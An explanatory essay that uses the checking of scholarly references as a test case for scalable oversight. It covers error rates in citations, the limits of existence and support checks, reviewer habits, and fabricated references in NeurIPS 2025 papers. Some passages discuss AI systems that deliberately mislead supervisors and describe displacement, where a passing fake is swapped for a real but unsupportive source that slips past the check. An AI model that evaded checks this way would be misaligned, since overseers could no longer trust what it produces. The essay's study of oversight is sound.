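# Checking references at scale as a test of scalable oversight

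## What a reference allows an overseer to check

A reference is an entry in a work's bibliography that identifies a source. It usually gives the authors, title, year and place of publication, and often a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register for a document. A citation is the place in the text where the writer uses the reference to support a statement. Together they tell a reader who doubts the statement where to check it. This system has never been fully reliable. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind the small citation numbers in a medical article may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

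With language models, the AI systems that write text for chatbots and research assistants, producing one more plausible reference takes almost no effort, but readers, reviewers and editors still spend substantial effort checking it (Abbonato, 2026, *CheckIfExist*). Programmers have responded with software that checks references automatically. Whether this software can keep up is a small, concrete version of a general problem in AI safety, which is how to supervise AI work that people could not reliably check unaided, either because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight.

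### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose a manuscript contains this sentence: "Because short naps on night shifts halve nurses' medication errors, hospitals should schedule them." The word "errors" is followed by a citation to Harlow and Pettit, "Napping and medication errors on hospital night wards", *Journal of Ward Practice*, 2014. The sentence, the researchers and the journal are invented. An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to accept the manuscript, can check the citation in two ways. An existence check tests whether the cited work exists and whether the bibliography describes it correctly. A support check tests whether the work backs the statement that cites it.

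The overseer searches for the paper's title in a scholarly database to find out whether the paper exists. Abbonato's tool automates this search and returns an answer within seconds. It searches Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref, which holds records of more than 140 million works with DOIs. If no such paper exists, the entry is a fabricated reference. Many fabricated references contain genuine parts. Harlow and Pettit might be real sleep researchers and the journal might be real, while only the title is made up. A fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications is called a chimeric reference.

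A failed search does not prove that a work does not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, inspected references that their software could not match. When the software had missed a real source, it was usually because the source was not an academic work or the software had misread the title. An overseer can therefore confirm that a paper exists with one match, but may have to search publishers' sites and institutional archives to establish that it does not.

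Now suppose the overseer finds the paper, but its record gives the year as 2016 and lists a third author. The manuscript then contains a metadata error, a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. Someone has to compare the fields one by one to catch it, even after finding the paper in a database. Human annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, checked the title, author list, venue, year and identifiers against the records they retrieved. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) rank types of faulty reference by the effort a human needs to verify them. One lookup is enough to catch a DOI that leads nowhere, while a real DOI that leads to another paper requires a comparison across fields. The hardest group includes titles that differ from a real one by a word or two and entries that are wholly invented but realistic.

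The line between a metadata error and a fabrication is not settled. The *CiteAudit* annotators labelled a citation "hallucinated" if no record matched it or if critical details were demonstrably inconsistent. Kim and colleagues found that reclassifying entries that describe a real work inaccurately changes which checker ranks first. A workable rule is to count a wrong year or venue as a metadata error if the entry refers to an identifiable work, and to count the reference as fabricated if it doesn't, no matter how many of its details are genuine.

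Finally, suppose that the paper exists and the bibliography describes it correctly, but Harlow and Pettit measured how sleepy the nurses felt and never counted medication errors. This is a quotation error, which means that the cited source exists but does not support the statement. The term covers paraphrase as well as words in quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) separates major errors, in which the citing text seriously misrepresents the source, from minor ones. One of its examples of a major error is a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources that did not mention the condition. A minor error reported "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients.

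### Why the last answer costs most

A support check has several steps, and each can fail. The overseer first has to work out what the source is supposed to support. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties that human readers resolve almost without noticing but software does not. A sentence may contain material that the source was never meant to support, such as the writer's own recommendation in the example that hospitals schedule naps. It may frame the finding from a different perspective than the source does. Or it may combine several claims, so that evidence for one is mistaken for evidence for all.

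The checker next needs the full text, since titles and database records rarely establish what a study found. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tried to download 992 cited works automatically and obtained 57.6% of them. The rate was 86% in computer science but 35% in biomedicine, the field that would include the nurses' study. More than half of the works it failed to obtain had no free copy on the web. The checker must then find the relevant passage, which the paper's tool did for 98% of test claims when it searched abstracts and 68% when it searched complete papers. Finally, the checker must compare the passage with the claim. In a trial on eight manuscripts, the tool's verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 71% of the time.

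The whole procedure is still cheap. The system built by He and colleagues costs about 1.2 US cents per citation by their estimate, and roughly one cent of that goes on feeding the full text of the source to a language model. But it is slow compared with a database lookup. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, reports that checking a typical paper with 50 references takes about 800 calls to a language model and up to 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, with most of that time spent on the claims. People need far more effort to do the same checks, and Samsonau estimates that a careful reviewer reads at most a handful of the cited works from beginning to end.

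More effort does not make the verdict certain either. Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is no gold standard for judging quotation errors and that personal judgement is always involved. In the seven studies that reported how well two raters agreed, the average kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators which of nine kinds of error a citation contained and reports kappas of 0.76 on one small sample and 0.63 on another. These figures are respectable for a matter of judgement, but they mean that two competent people will sometimes read a source carefully and still disagree about whether it supports a claim, which seldom happens when the question is whether a paper exists.

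### The problem of a supervisor with too little time or knowledge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out the problem of scalable oversight using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect each of the robot's many training attempts for that long, so its trainers have to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These checks measure the real goal imperfectly, and a robot trained on them alone may learn that hiding a mess under the rug scores as well as removing it. The paper proposes making better use of limited inspection time, for instance by combining rare thorough inspections with frequent quick ones and learning when the quick ones can be trusted.

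An existence check is fairly similar to looking for visible dirt, and a support check is fairly similar to the long inspection. The equivalent of the rug would be a real, correctly described paper that has nothing to do with the sentence citing it.

Later work put more weight on a supervisor's lack of knowledge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, including systems that deliberately mislead their supervisors. To study this before such systems existed, they adopted a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and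 the experts mark the result at the end.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that shortage of time is the more central case. An AI system may take many actions that a person could eventually understand, but nobody has time to study them all. The time a supervisor can spend on each action determines how subtle a fault must be to escape notice. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) likewise expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human supervisors long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

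People who check references can lack both time and expertise. Peer reviewers who took part in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they had no time to go through every cited paper, and one expected to struggle with citations from an unfamiliar field even with enough time. A quick lookup saves time but does little for a reviewer who cannot tell whether a study of sleepiness bears on medication errors.

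### What makes references a good test, and where the comparison breaks down

Supervisors have no answer key for most of what they would like to know about AI work, but they can check whether a cited reference exists. Zhao and colleagues chose citations for this reason, writing that "a cited reference exists or it does not." Because lookup is quick, researchers can check millions of references instead of a sample, and can score a checker against the truth instead of someone's opinion. They also have a baseline for measuring changes after the arrival of language models, because investigators had been counting quotation errors in medical journals since the 1980s (about one quotation in six, in Baethge and Jergas's pooled estimate).

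Zhao and colleagues say science is arguably the best setting for finding and removing invented information, because it has rich indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of editorial review. Success at checking references would therefore be weak evidence that oversight works elsewhere, but failure would be fairly strong evidence of a problem.

The comparison is also limited because most bad references seem to come from carelessness rather than deception. Abbonato attributes traditional errors mainly to transcription mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues think it plausible that authors now adopt a model's suggestions without fully vetting them. Exceptions include the paper mills mentioned by Liu and colleagues, which sell authorship and citations. But catching careless authors does not show that a checker would catch a capable system trying to get past it, and deliberate deception is a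 large part of what worries researchers in scalable oversight.

Looking up a reference is also much easier than judging reasoning, because no registry lists the valid steps of an argument or the sound designs for an experiment. Checking whether a source supports a statement is closer to judging reasoning, but it tests only that support, so a citation can pass when both the statement and its source are false. Access to sources also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, including the answers that were wrong.

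Most studies of citations are about the reliability of the scholarly record and do not use the term "scalable oversight". Treating their results as evidence about supervising AI is an interpretation.

### Two criteria for a check

One criterion for a check is whether it finds the errors it targets. Kim and colleagues compare checkers by two rates that do not depend on how common bad references are. An editor needs two more rates to know how far to trust a flag. The figures below describe a hypothetical batch of 10,000 references.

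| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all references examined that are bad | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Detection rate | Share of bad references that the checker flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of good references that the checker wrongly flags | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged references that really are bad | 90 of 585, or about 15% |

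If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, precision equals *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). About 85% of the references that the checker in the table flags are good, even though the checker seems accurate, because good references far outnumber bad ones. If 10% of the references were bad, the same checker would have a precision of 67%.

The calculation should also include the people who review the flags. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical treatment of when a person should accept a model's answer, requires one figure for how often a check passes a false claim and another for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as another verification stage whose reliability somebody has to establish.

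The other criterion is whether the total number of errors then falls. Imagine 1,000 citations, of which 10 rest on fabricated references and 150 are quotation errors. A journal introduces a flawless check that every cited work exists. The writers who cited the fabricated references, or the language models they use, replace each one with a real paper on roughly the right subject that does not support the sentence. Fabrications fall to zero, quotation errors rise to 160, and the total is still 160. This is displacement, in which a rise in errors a check cannot detect offsets a fall in errors it can. The offset may be partial. If the writers replaced 6 of the 10 with sources that did support their sentences, the total would fall to 154. The check would have removed 6 errors, although its own statistics would show a fall of 10.

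An overseer cannot tell from the checker's output which of these has happened. Even for errors that a checker is built to find, the number of flags is an uncertain measure. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats the reported rate of unsupported citations as depending on both the citations and the program that judges them. To measure the total number of errors, someone has to read a sample of the cited sources, including those for references that passed, both before and after the check comes into use.

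## How often references were wrong before language models

Medical researchers have been checking samples of references against the cited sources since 1985, when De Lacey, Record and Wade published what was probably the first such study. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reports that the team found quotation errors in 15% of 300 references and considered 6.3% of the references "seriously misleading". Dozens of teams have since done similar studies. Their results show how much error there was before language models, and so how much an automated check would have to remove.

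### How the studies work

A team usually picks several journals in its own specialty and randomly samples references from their articles. It obtains each cited work, finds where the article cites it and compares the statement with the source. In 15 of the 28 studies that Jergas and Baethge collected, at least two people graded the citations independently.

The graders then sort the errors into major ones, where the source contradicts the statement, fails to back it or is unrelated to it, and minor ones. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* gives examples of both. One article cited a paper for the claim that drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was about treatment and did not discuss causes. Another stated that the average blood lead levels in a group of people were below those usually associated with kidney failure. Its source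 was a study of lead poisoning in rats, whose kidneys went on failing after their lead levels returned to normal. An article with a minor error reported no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, when the source had found no association with breast cancer in particular.

Some teams count a secondary citation as a minor error and others do not. In a secondary citation, a writer cites a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else. The statement may well be true, but a reader who follows the reference does not reach the evidence.

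Jergas and Baethge left out of their count any reference too faulty for the graders to trace to its source. The rates below therefore cover only references that led to a real, obtainable work, and they provide no pre-2023 baseline for untraceable ones.

### One reference in four, or one citation in six

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies published between 1985 and 2013, covering 7,321 references. They estimated error rates of 11.9% for major errors, 11.5% for minor errors and 25.4% for all errors together (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). At the rate for major errors, about six references in an article with 50 would be completely wrong. Rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83.0%, and Jergas and Baethge warn readers to treat the pooled figure as an average of very mixed studies, not a final number. Poor study design does not seem to explain the high rates. Studies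 with random sampling and at least two graders found more errors than the others (29.9% against 21.5%), although the difference could be due to chance.

The same researchers, Baethge and Jergas, published an update in 2025 that added 18 studies, for a total of 46 studies and 32,074 citations made between 1984 and 2022. They put the total error rate at 16.9% (14.1% to 20.0%), with 8.0% major errors (6.4% to 10.0%) and 7.8% minor errors (5.7% to 10.5%). In the 18 studies that reported secondary citations, these made up 5.3%.

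Almost all of the fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from a change in how the rate is calculated. Writers often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose an article has 10 references and cites them 16 times, and two of those citations are wrong. The error rate is 20% if you divide by the number of references and 12.5% if you divide by the number of citations. Most of the older studies used the number of references. In the update, Baethge and Jergas preferred the number of citations, and for the 22 studies that had not reported it, they estimated it from an average of 1.56 citations per reference. When they applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the rate was 17.0%. They found no trend across the four decades in total, major or minor errors, or in secondary citations.

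Mogull had made the same correction in 2017 with a narrower selection. He kept 15 studies that set out to represent medicine or one of its specialties, and left out secondary citations wherever the data allowed. These studies found 0.241 errors per reference. With an estimated 1.66 citations per reference, the error rate is 14.5% of citations (10.5% to 18.6%). About two-thirds of the errors were major.

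The correction may go too far. Mogull notes that many of the original teams recorded a single verdict for each reference, even when an article cited it several times. Dividing by the number of citations in such a study can make the error rate too low, because the total includes citations whose errors were never counted. Consistent with this, Baethge and Jergas found a rate of 12.7% in the studies where they had to estimate the number of citations and 21.5% in those that supplied enough data. They think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

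Comparing an old error rate per reference with a new error rate per citation would show an improvement of about eight percentage points that came only from the change in unit.

### General science journals and the authors' own verdicts

Most of this research covers medical specialties. In *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, Smith and Cumberledge (2020) examined 250 random citations from high-impact journals and found errors in 25% of them. Times Higher Education lists the journals as *Science*, *Science Advances*, *Nature*, *Nature Communications* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and reports that about half of the errors (12.9% of all citations) were statements that no outside source could have substantiated. In some papers, for instance, the whole methods section was one sentence saying that the researchers had used the methods of an earlier paper, which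 the earlier paper cannot confirm. In a further 8.5% of citations, the source did not support the claim, and in 3.6% it supported only part of it. Only about 12% of the citations therefore had the kind of error that the medical studies count.

Pavlovic, Weissgerber and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are citations of frequently cited papers in biomedical literature?*, started instead from frequently cited papers and collected the articles that cited them. The cited papers' first authors helped judge whether each citation was accurate. The team first reviewed 2,526 citations of 14 papers from the University of Belgrade's medical faculty, then 4,912 citations of 13 papers from a division of the Mayo Clinic in the United States. At least one citation was inaccurate in 11% of the citing articles in the first set and 15% in the second. *Citation accuracy* (2026), an online summary of this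 literature, gives the rates per citation as 7.2% and 10.3%.

The most common error, found in 38.4% of the inaccurate citations, was citing a finding that was not in the cited paper. Inaccurate citations were more common in reviews than in other articles, and when the cited paper was older.

A first author knows the cited paper better than any outside grader, and so could report more errors by noticing subtle misreadings, or fewer by tolerating flattering exaggerations. The choice of papers also affects the error rate. Jergas and Baethge left three studies of single papers out of their main analysis because researchers may have picked those papers after noticing that others misquoted them. In one of these studies, 53 of 150 references to an article on hand surgery contained major errors. Pavlovic and colleagues chose papers by citation count, which avoids that problem, but their results apply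 only to well-known work.

| Source | Sample | Counted per | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 medical studies | Reference, in most studies | 25.4% |
| Mogull | 15 medical studies | Citation, partly estimated | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 medical studies | Citation, partly estimated | 16.9% |
| Smith and Cumberledge | 250 citations in general science journals | Citation | 25%, about half of it impossible to substantiate |
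| Pavlovic and colleagues | Citations of 27 frequently cited papers | Citing article | 11% and 15% |

### Why the estimates differ

The unit of counting and the definition of an error account for much of the spread in the table. The choice of journals also has a large effect, even within one specialty. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals that used similar methods and sampled articles only a year or two apart. One reported an error rate of 38% and the other 20%. Their results nearly matched for the two journals they had in common (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other), so the gap probably came from the journals they did not share. A journal's prestige is a poor guide to its error rate, since Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite them, to have fewer errors.

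Graders differ most over small faults. Only one study in the 2015 review reported agreement on minor errors separately, and its kappa was 0.26, not far above chance. Teams also differ in how strictly they judge whether a source supports a claim. If an article says that psychiatrists have long debated a question, a strict grader would want a source that documents the debate. In an earlier study, Baethge and a colleague accepted sources that were only examples of the debate.

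The studies agree much better on serious errors. The 2025 update found major errors in 8.0% of citations. Mogull's data contain 521 major errors in an estimated 5,535 citations, or 9.4%, although the two reviews share many studies. Smith and Cumberledge classed 8.5% of citations as plainly unsubstantiated. Jergas and Baethge report that a check of 306 references in ecology found 7.2% did not support the statement they were cited for. About one citation in twelve therefore seems a reasonable baseline for serious errors, and a safer one than any of the total error rates.

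Before language models, the error rate for references was lower than the widely quoted figure. Peoples, Østbye and Yan (2023) state in *Burden of proof* that up to 25% of citations in the general scientific literature are inaccurate. The "up to" matters because both of the well-known 25% estimates fall considerably when they count only citations whose source doesn't support the claim.

Baethge and Jergas say there is little firm evidence about how much these errors harm science. They cite an earlier study by Baethge in which 21% of wrong citations were rated highly important to the paper's message, 74% of intermediate importance and 5% negligible, but a paper's conclusions can hold even if one of its citations is wrong.

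### Wrong details in references to real works

Metadata errors were even more common. De Lacey's team found at least one in almost a quarter of references, and judged the errors in 8% of these faulty references serious enough to prevent a reader from retrieving the article, according to *Citation Analysis* (Nicolaisen, 2007), as quoted in the Gwern.net essay *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*. A later review by Wager and Middleton covered more than 27,000 references in biomedical journals and found a median error rate of 38%, with individual studies ranging from 4% to 67% (according to *Citation accuracy*). Moed and Vriens, whose study Nicolaisen also describes, compared about 4,500 papers with the articles that cited them and found a discrepancy in the title, author name or page number in almost 10% of citations.

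These rates vary so widely partly because a missing initial and a wrong volume number can each count as one error. Software did not end the problem. Scheinfeld and Chung (2024), in *MEDLINE citation tool accuracy*, tested the buttons that generate references in two medical databases, and none of the 60 references they examined was completely correct.

Misprints can also create references to works that don't exist. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed a citation dataset for the journal *Physical Review D* that appeared to contain 24,295 papers. They later discovered that 5,735 of these were misprinted references to other papers. About 5% of all the citations in the dataset were to these nonexistent papers.

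### What repeated misprints suggest about reading

Each distinct misprint in that dataset occurred three times on average. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury had already used repeated misprints to estimate how many people read the papers they cite.

An invented example shows their reasoning. Suppose 1,000 articles cite a paper that begins on page 1181, and 20 of them print a wrong page number. If all 20 writers had made their mistakes independently, there would be nearly 20 different wrong numbers. Instead there are five: twelve articles give 1811, four give 1118, two give 1191, and two more each give a wrong number of their own. So five writers introduced a misprint and 15 copied one, or three copies for each original. Someone who copies a reference without checking it cannot tell whether it is misprinted, so three correct references should also be copied for each one taken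 from the paper itself. On this reasoning, only one writer in four consulted the paper.

If *T* is the total number of misprinted citations and *D* the number of distinct misprints, the estimated share of citers who consulted the original is

*R* ≈ *D* / *T*

which is 5/20, or 25%, in the example. Some writers introduce a fresh misprint while copying, and a correction for this uses the total number of citations, *N*:

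*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*)

The correction hardly matters when misprints are rare. It lowers the figure in the example to 24.6%.

A physics paper that Kosterlitz and Thouless published in 1973 had 4,301 citations by late 2002, of which 196 contained misprints in the volume, page or year. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Dividing distinct misprints by total misprints gives an estimate that 23% of citers had read the paper, and a corrected formula gives 22%. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the corrected formula to twelve famous papers and got estimates between 11% and 58%. When they assumed a single rate for all twelve and ran simulations, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the rate was below 34%. They conclude that writers copy about 70% to 90% of scientific citations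 from other papers' reference lists.

Critics raised several statistical objections, and Simkin and Roychowdhury tested some of them on the same paper. An author may repeat their own misprint in later articles, but allowing for this raises the simple estimate only from 23% to 29%. The database may have introduced errors, and it had done so in 16 of 88 cases they looked up. Some slips are easier to make than others, so two writers could make the same one by chance. But for the most common misprint to occur 78 times this way, about 40% of all writers who made any slip would have had to make that one, which is very unlikely.

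The method is also limited because misprints are rare, so only heavily cited papers have enough to analyse. The twelve papers had between 397 and 4,301 citations each. Writers mostly find such papers in other people's reference lists. In the model, a larger share of citing writers have read the paper when it is obscure. About four have read a paper with ten citations, and the average share across *Physical Review D* is about one-third.

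A more basic objection is that copying a reference does not prove that the paper went unread. A writer may read a paper carefully and later paste its details from another article when compiling the bibliography. Jergas and Baethge make this point, though they think it plausible that some citing without reading occurs in medicine too. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so a writer with the paper at hand had little reason to copy. They add that anyone who used a misprinted reference to look for the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. These replies are reasonable for 1985, but weaker for a writer who found the paper through a search engine. Simkin and Roychowdhury also concede in their later work that the inference "cannot be rigorously proved".

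Their definition of a reader creates the opposite problem, because it includes anyone who at least consulted a trusted source for the reference, such as a reliable database. Someone who took the details from a database and never opened the paper therefore counts as a reader. The method measures where writers got their bibliographic details, which is only indirect evidence of whether they read the paper.

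The quotation-error studies provide a rough cross-check on the estimate that four in five citers had not opened the source. If the estimate is right and also holds in medicine, most of those citers must still have described the source acceptably, since only about one medical citation in six is wrong. A writer who copies a reference can copy an accurate description along with it, so an overseer can infer little about the share of wrong citations from the share of unread sources.

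The misprint study would be hard to repeat today. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* points out that reference managers now fetch clean details automatically, so misprints would become rarer even if writers read no more of the papers they cite than before.

### A claim that spread through real references

Writers copy claims as well as page numbers. According to Simkin and Roychowdhury, Hoerman and Nowicke studied a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset that the sociologists Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Pavlovic and colleagues found that about one-fifth of the inaccurate citations in their study appeared to have been copied from earlier papers.

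*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped the citations among all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known for accumulating in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then injures those muscles.

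Greenberg identified three ways in which citation had given the belief more authority than the evidence justified. In citation bias, writers cited the papers that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it. In amplification, papers with no new data on the question cited earlier papers in its favour, so the apparent support grew without new evidence. Invention includes cases in which later papers cited a hypothesis as fact. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, adds that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and that two of these used the same data without citing each other. Greenberg also used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the text of research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. He found the same distortions there, and some applicants had used them to justify their requests for money.

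This is one case, and Greenberg chose the belief himself, so it cannot show how often such distortion happens. It does show that a literature can mislead its readers even when every reference leads to a real paper and would pass an existence check. A support check could catch invention if the checker noticed that the source had offered only a hypothesis. But many of the citations involved in bias and amplification would pass, because the cited papers did contain the claims attributed to them. To detect these two distortions, someone would have to look for the papers that nobody cited and trace each chain of citations back to its data.

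## How rarely authors, reviewers and readers check sources

Errors like these persist only while nobody checks the source. The author who chooses the reference can check it, as can peer reviewers and an editor before publication and readers afterwards. Researchers have asked these people how often they check and have also examined the errors they missed. People report fairly careful habits, but the missed errors suggest that they seldom check thoroughly.

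### What authors say they do

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers in AI, computer security and related fields for *GHOSTCITE* and received 94 valid responses. They recruited people through social media and by emailing 300 researchers from conference committees and author lists. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had published five papers or fewer.

The headline result, that 41.5% of authors copy BibTeX entries without checking them, includes everyone who said they had ever done so. (BibTeX is a file format for bibliographic details, and many websites generate entries in it on request.) Of the 94 respondents, 27.7% said they did this "rarely" and 13.8% said "often", so about one in seven admit to a habit.

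Other answers suggest more care. Of the 84 people who said how often they verify that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, 57.1% chose "every single time" and 23.8% "most of the time". Yet 45.2% of them would cite a paper based on its abstract or title if they could not get the full text. These answers can both be true, since an abstract may contain the claim, but they are harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that about one citation in twelve seriously misrepresents its source. Either authors check less than they say, or they check and still get it wrong, and a survey cannot show which. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence.

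Authors who use AI tools know that the tools can invent references. Fifty respondents ask general chatbots to find references, and 31 of them said that at least a fifth of the suggested papers do not exist. Of the 75 who use AI tools for research, 86.7% said they always look up AI-suggested references, even when every detail seems right. But 13 had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text. Two said that if an AI-generated reference had a broken link or DOI, they would keep the reference and delete the DOI, which removes a clue that a reviewer could have used.

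### What reviewers say they do

Only 30 people answered the survey's questions for reviewers. Seven said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it and five said they do not look at it. Xu and colleagues combine the last two groups to report that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 59% and 88%.

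Twenty-eight reviewers look at references to find important related work that the authors have left out, but only ten do so to check whether the cited papers exist. Two frequently click a DOI link in a submission to confirm that a paper exists, 13 do so occasionally, and 15 do so rarely or never. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* covers more reviewers. The researchers interviewed 12 and then surveyed 203 who had published at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, or AAAI 2026, a leading AI conference. Only about 3.5% of the people invited completed the survey. Those who did were probably more interested in citations than most reviewers, so the results may overestimate how common checking is.

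Even in this group, few reviewers said they verify almost all citations to unfamiliar work. The interviewees put novelty and other matters first. They spent their checking time on the citations the paper's argument depends on, such as those that define the research gap or the methods the paper must outperform. One said that a paper might contain a hundred citations, but only three to five really matter. Several skipped citations in background passages if the surrounding text seemed reasonable. One opened sources mainly to learn something, not to check the authors' claims.

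The survey shows the same pattern. The odds that a reviewer would report more thorough checking were about 3.6 times as high for citations of methods as for citations of historical background. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but predictably, a bad reference is least likely to be caught in a background sentence that sounds right.

Lack of time was the most common obstacle, reported by 87.7% of reviewers. It was followed by difficulty finding the relevant passage in the source (63.1%), mental effort (47.3%), unfamiliarity with the field (43.3%) and lack of access to the cited paper (40.4%).

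Reviewers also get little instruction on checking citations. The same team read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences. Only those of ICLR, a machine learning conference, encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Of the 188 surveyed reviewers who consult guidelines, 7.5% had seen detailed instructions on verifying citations. Reviewers who read guidelines more closely also reported checking more citations, but this may be because conscientious people do more of both.

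### How many planted errors reviewers find

Experimenters can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 1998, Godlee and colleagues sent out a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on two of them on average. Neither hiding the authors' identities from the reviewers nor requiring them to sign their reports made a significant difference.

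Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2008. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, describes how the team added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. All three papers reported randomised trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

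These experiments tested errors in general, so they do not give a detection rate for bad references, but they give little reason to expect a high one. Reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the parts of a paper that they consider it their main job to check, and they give references less attention. But a nonexistent paper is easier to expose than a flawed analysis if somebody looks it up.

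Journals usually rely on more than one reviewer, which should help. If three reviewers worked independently, each found 2.6 of nine errors and found every error equally easy to spot, together they would find about 64% of the errors. They would find fewer if they all skipped the same citations, and the interviews suggest that reviewers tend to skip the same kinds.

Training reviewers does not seem to be an easy remedy. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, which included 616 reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely.

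### Fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025

NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, and at least three reviewers assessed each one. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 faulty references that the company's software flagged and a member of staff then confirmed.

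The company gives the number of papers as 51 in its text but 53 in the heading of its table, and most later reports repeat 53. The table lists 100 references from 51 different papers, so 51 appears to be correct. Either number is about 1% of the papers scanned. Forty-seven of the 51 papers contain one or two of the references, and one paper contains 13.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault and then recorded a secondary fault for each.

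| Fault | Main fault | Secondary fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: no detail matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial corruption: real and invented details mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Hijacked identifier: a working DOI, link or preprint number that leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder: template text that nobody filled in | 2 | 4 |
| Plausible title: suits the field but belongs to no real work | 1 | 63 |

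The classification suggests why a quick look would not have been enough. A title that fits the subject raises no suspicion, and a reviewer who clicked on any of the 33 hijacked identifiers would have reached a real paper. Ansari argues that a checker therefore has to confirm that the authors, title, venue, date and identifier all belong to the same work. But six of the references contained unfinished template text. In one, the authors were listed as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and the identifier was still "to be updated". Anyone reading that entry could have seen the problem without looking anything up.

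Ansari's coding procedure assigned a secondary fault to every reference, so it was almost inevitable that 100% of them would combine more than one kind of deception. The paper presents this result as a critical finding, which makes it sound stronger than it is. Ansari was also the only coder, so nobody measured how consistently two people would apply the categories.

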